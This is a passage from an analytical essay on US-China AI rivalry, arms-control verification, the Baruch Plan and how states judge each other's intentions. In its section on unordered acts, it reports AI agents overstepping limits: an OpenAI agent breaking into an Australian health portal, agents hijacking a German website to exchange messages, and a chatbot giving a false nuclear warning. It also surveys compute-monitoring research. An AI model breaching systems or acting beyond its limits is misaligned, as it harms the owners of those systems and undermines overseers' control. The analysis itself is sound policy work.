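Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. The evidence that a system is military may lie deep in its code, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They suggest that governments try to limit how states use AI rather than which systems they possess, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

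Their forecast may be too gloomy because it treats AI as a single thing. Coe and Vaynman note that making fuel for nuclear bombs takes a few large plants, whereas turning the fuel into a weapon is a small job that a state could hide on many bases. AI may divide in a similar way. Training the largest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, but running or adapting a finished model takes much less hardware. Inspectors might be able to check a limit on training even if they could not check one on running or adapting models.

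Researchers have started to look for an AI equivalent of the sensor at the factory gate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the same two needs, proving compliance and protecting secrets, and judges that secure processors are for now better suited to small checks on single chips than to verifying a whole training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power measurements alone limit hidden computation only weakly, and that giving the verifier more access helps considerably.

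The trade-off makes it harder for governments to grant more access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising methods, some of them for finding secret projects, and includes loss of privacy among their drawbacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat such methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments that do not trust the monitoring could open all their computing work to each other, or switch off their chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. Agreeing to either would be a very costly signal, so a government probably would not agree.

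### The Baruch Plan

Rival governments have tried once before to control a new capability from its start. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for controlling atomic energy, the first two from 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control atomic energy and send inspectors, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union by proposing that states ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months (Nuremberg.media, *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR*, 2021).

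The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the veto and about whether international control or disarmament should come first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each following a further step in international control, while Moscow wanted nuclear weapons banned before serious talks. The American plan would have let foreigners inspect Soviet territory while America still had its bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have disarmed America before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

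Moscow's position on inspection then softened, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes cables from Stalin's files, reports that a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet case looked weak because Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. On 30 December the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

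An American who took the November wording as a sign of new Soviet intentions would have been wrong. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The two governments seem to have judged each other's intentions fairly well, but this did not help them agree.

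Much of this could recur with AI. The leading country would want rules that preserve its lead until the last stage, while the country behind would want to bind the leader first and keep building in the meantime. Either might praise inspection to win votes. Time records the Soviet objection that inspection was incompatible with national security, and a Chinese or American general could object to opening a data centre to inspectors on the same grounds.

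But in 1946 only one country had the bomb, its government owned every part of the project, and Hiroshima had shown what the weapon did. Inspectors could have weighed uranium, and when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American aircraft detected the fallout within days. With AI, several companies in both the United States and China already have strong models, which they can copy like any other file, and there will be no explosion to detect when one of them passes some threshold. Vaynman and Volpe also think states later accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because nuclear technology had few uses. If they are right about AI, states that fail to agree on controls at first will not accept inspections later, as they did with nuclear technology.

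### When companies act

Private firms make many of the decisions that a foreign government would like to attribute to a state. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusations unfounded.

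Even if the accusation is accurate, Beijing's knowing about the copying would be weaker evidence of its aims than ordering it, and firms have an obvious commercial motive to copy a competitor. Stimson's experience in Manchuria suggests asking who could have stopped the firms. Beijing probably could have, so its tolerance would be some evidence of what it wants, but governments often tolerate profitable misconduct for no strategic reason.

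Chinese observers face the same problem with American executives. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned about the dangers of AI while urging continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that many in China see such warnings as self-serving and as an attempt to hold their country back. They may be right about the effect of his advice, but they cannot tell from a company's argument for a policy why the American government adopted it.

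### Acts that nobody ordered

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Australia's public health insurance system and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australian ministers called the impact relatively minor but the breach unacceptable.

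Nobody in Canberra seems to have suspected an American operation. Australia is an ally, and the portal held little worth stealing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Channel 4 News that if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese system, or the reverse, people would not know whether the model had gone wrong or somebody had acted deliberately.

If a faulty AI agent broke into a rival's systems, the rival would have reasons to suspect that the intrusion was deliberate. Washington and Beijing already accuse each other of state hacking, and *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports the dispute from the Chinese side. States also use AI agents for deliberate intrusions. Anthropic said in 2025 that a group it confidently judged to be Chinese-sponsored had directed its Claude agents against about 30 institutions, according to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents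 startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. A government caught in a deliberate intrusion could now blame a faulty agent, so a rival would give that explanation little weight even when it was true.

A suspicious rival could have taken the silence over the Australian incident for concealment. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly two months after it happened. The company wrote to the Australian agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public, where the message sat for a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI wrote. The delays look like muddle on both sides, but a rival that found the intruder in July would have heard nothing from anyone for weeks.

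The weight officials should give the silence depends on how companies normally behave. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials who discover a foreign agent in a government system think it 30% likely that the foreign state sent it, and that a state that had sent it would admit this first only 2% of the time. The table shows what the officials should conclude.

| Chance that a company reports a real accident before the victim finds it | Belief in a deliberate act if a report came first | Belief in a deliberate act if no report came |
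|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 34% |
| 80% | 1% | 68% |

When companies are slow to report accidents, the other side can infer almost nothing from their silence. Once companies usually report in time, an early report is very reassuring, but an accident that the company missed, and so did not report, looks much more like an attack. A good incident channel would therefore make most accidents less dangerous but a few more dangerous, unless both sides allowed for failures that nobody had yet noticed.

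China has already had to interpret one such event. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' website and used it to exchange messages. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, China's Ministry of State Security treated this as a safety failure made worse by slow disclosure. It did not present the takeover as an American plot. This is encouraging, but the website was neither Chinese nor official, and the agents had left more than 10,000 messages that made their purpose fairly clear.

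Alpert writes in *US v China* that the Australian case raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts without a political decision behind them. Such acts are older than AI, since the Japanese officers who seized Manchuria had no orders from their cabinet. Those officers, however, knew what they wanted, and the cabinet later kept what they took. After an AI incident, observers could likewise watch whether the government keeps what was taken. If the government whose company caused the breach makes that company return the data, hand over its records and shut the agent down, the act probably does not reflect the government's aims. If the government keeps the data and uses it, who gave the order matters much less.

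American agencies have begun to make the necessary distinction at home between AI incidents that an operator or adversary directed and those that neither did. Their October 2026 guidance uses the term "control incident" for the second kind, when a capable agent seriously breaches its limits. But Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that countries keep no shared record of such incidents, so each would have to decide alone whether a new one fits the pattern.

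AI can also cause observers to misread the evidence. In the spring of 2026 an American analyst used a chatbot to interpret a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly said it included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, citing CNN, reports that aircraft were in the air and troops were ready to board before officials checked the source.

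### Less time, and less to discover

Chamberlain took three years after the Rhineland crisis to give up his belief that Hitler's aims were limited, and Reagan took about as long to change his mind about Gorbachev. If a rival's AI capability doubled every six months, it would grow 64-fold in three years. By the time officials understood what the rival had meant to do with its first systems, they would be facing very different ones. Concessions would also stop being real sacrifices sooner. Gorbachev's troop cuts remained a sacrifice for years, but a country that scrapped its older chips might lose little, because it was about to replace them anyway.

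Leaders may also not yet have formed an intention for a rival to discover. In July 1914 the British cabinet had not decided whether to fight, but its ministers knew what the choices were. If an American president or a Chinese leader were asked today what he would do with an AI far stronger than his rival's, he would have to guess what the AI could do and what situation he would be in. A spy who learned his answer would still know little about what he would actually do.

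### How much of the old record still applies

These differences can be exaggerated. Britain and Germany competed over ships more than land, and Kennan and Novikov wrote mostly about each other's political systems. The habits of mind that misled these governments can arise without a territorial dispute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes American lobbyists who fought safety rules by arguing that the rules would hand China the lead. It also describes the Chinese government retreating from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Each country's fear of falling behind gives the other a reason to hurry, much as in any security spiral.

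Others think the success of arms control does not depend on the technology. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) dismisses the idea that opponents with hostile designs will limit the weapons their plans require. The naval treaties partly support this view, since limits on battleships were easy to verify and Japan still abandoned them in the 1930s, after its politics had changed. But the limits had held for over a decade, and Vaynman argues in a later book that political change can also help adversaries reach agreement, because a new leader or unrest at home creates uncertainty that can bring them to agree. A government can use inspections to check whether its rival is complying this year, but it still has to judge what the rival will want next.

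The historical cases are a fair guide to how suspicion between Washington and Beijing could grow, but a poorer guide to what might resolve it, because few actions involving AI are as public and as hard to explain away as Germany's occupation of Prague in 1939.

A country's computing power is easier to estimate than what it intends to do with it. The largest data centres are hard to hide from satellites, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so outsiders can estimate roughly how much computing power a country has. In some ways this should make AI easier to assess than the weapons of the past. But Selborne could tell from the make-up of the German fleet whom Germany expected to fight, while an official who knew about every chip in a Chinese or American data centre would still not know whether its owner was training a model to design medicines or to break into power stations.

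Published research reveals more about purpose, and researchers in both countries publish a great deal. If they stopped publishing, that would be informative too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right about the project, but he could not learn from the journals what Washington would do with the bomb.
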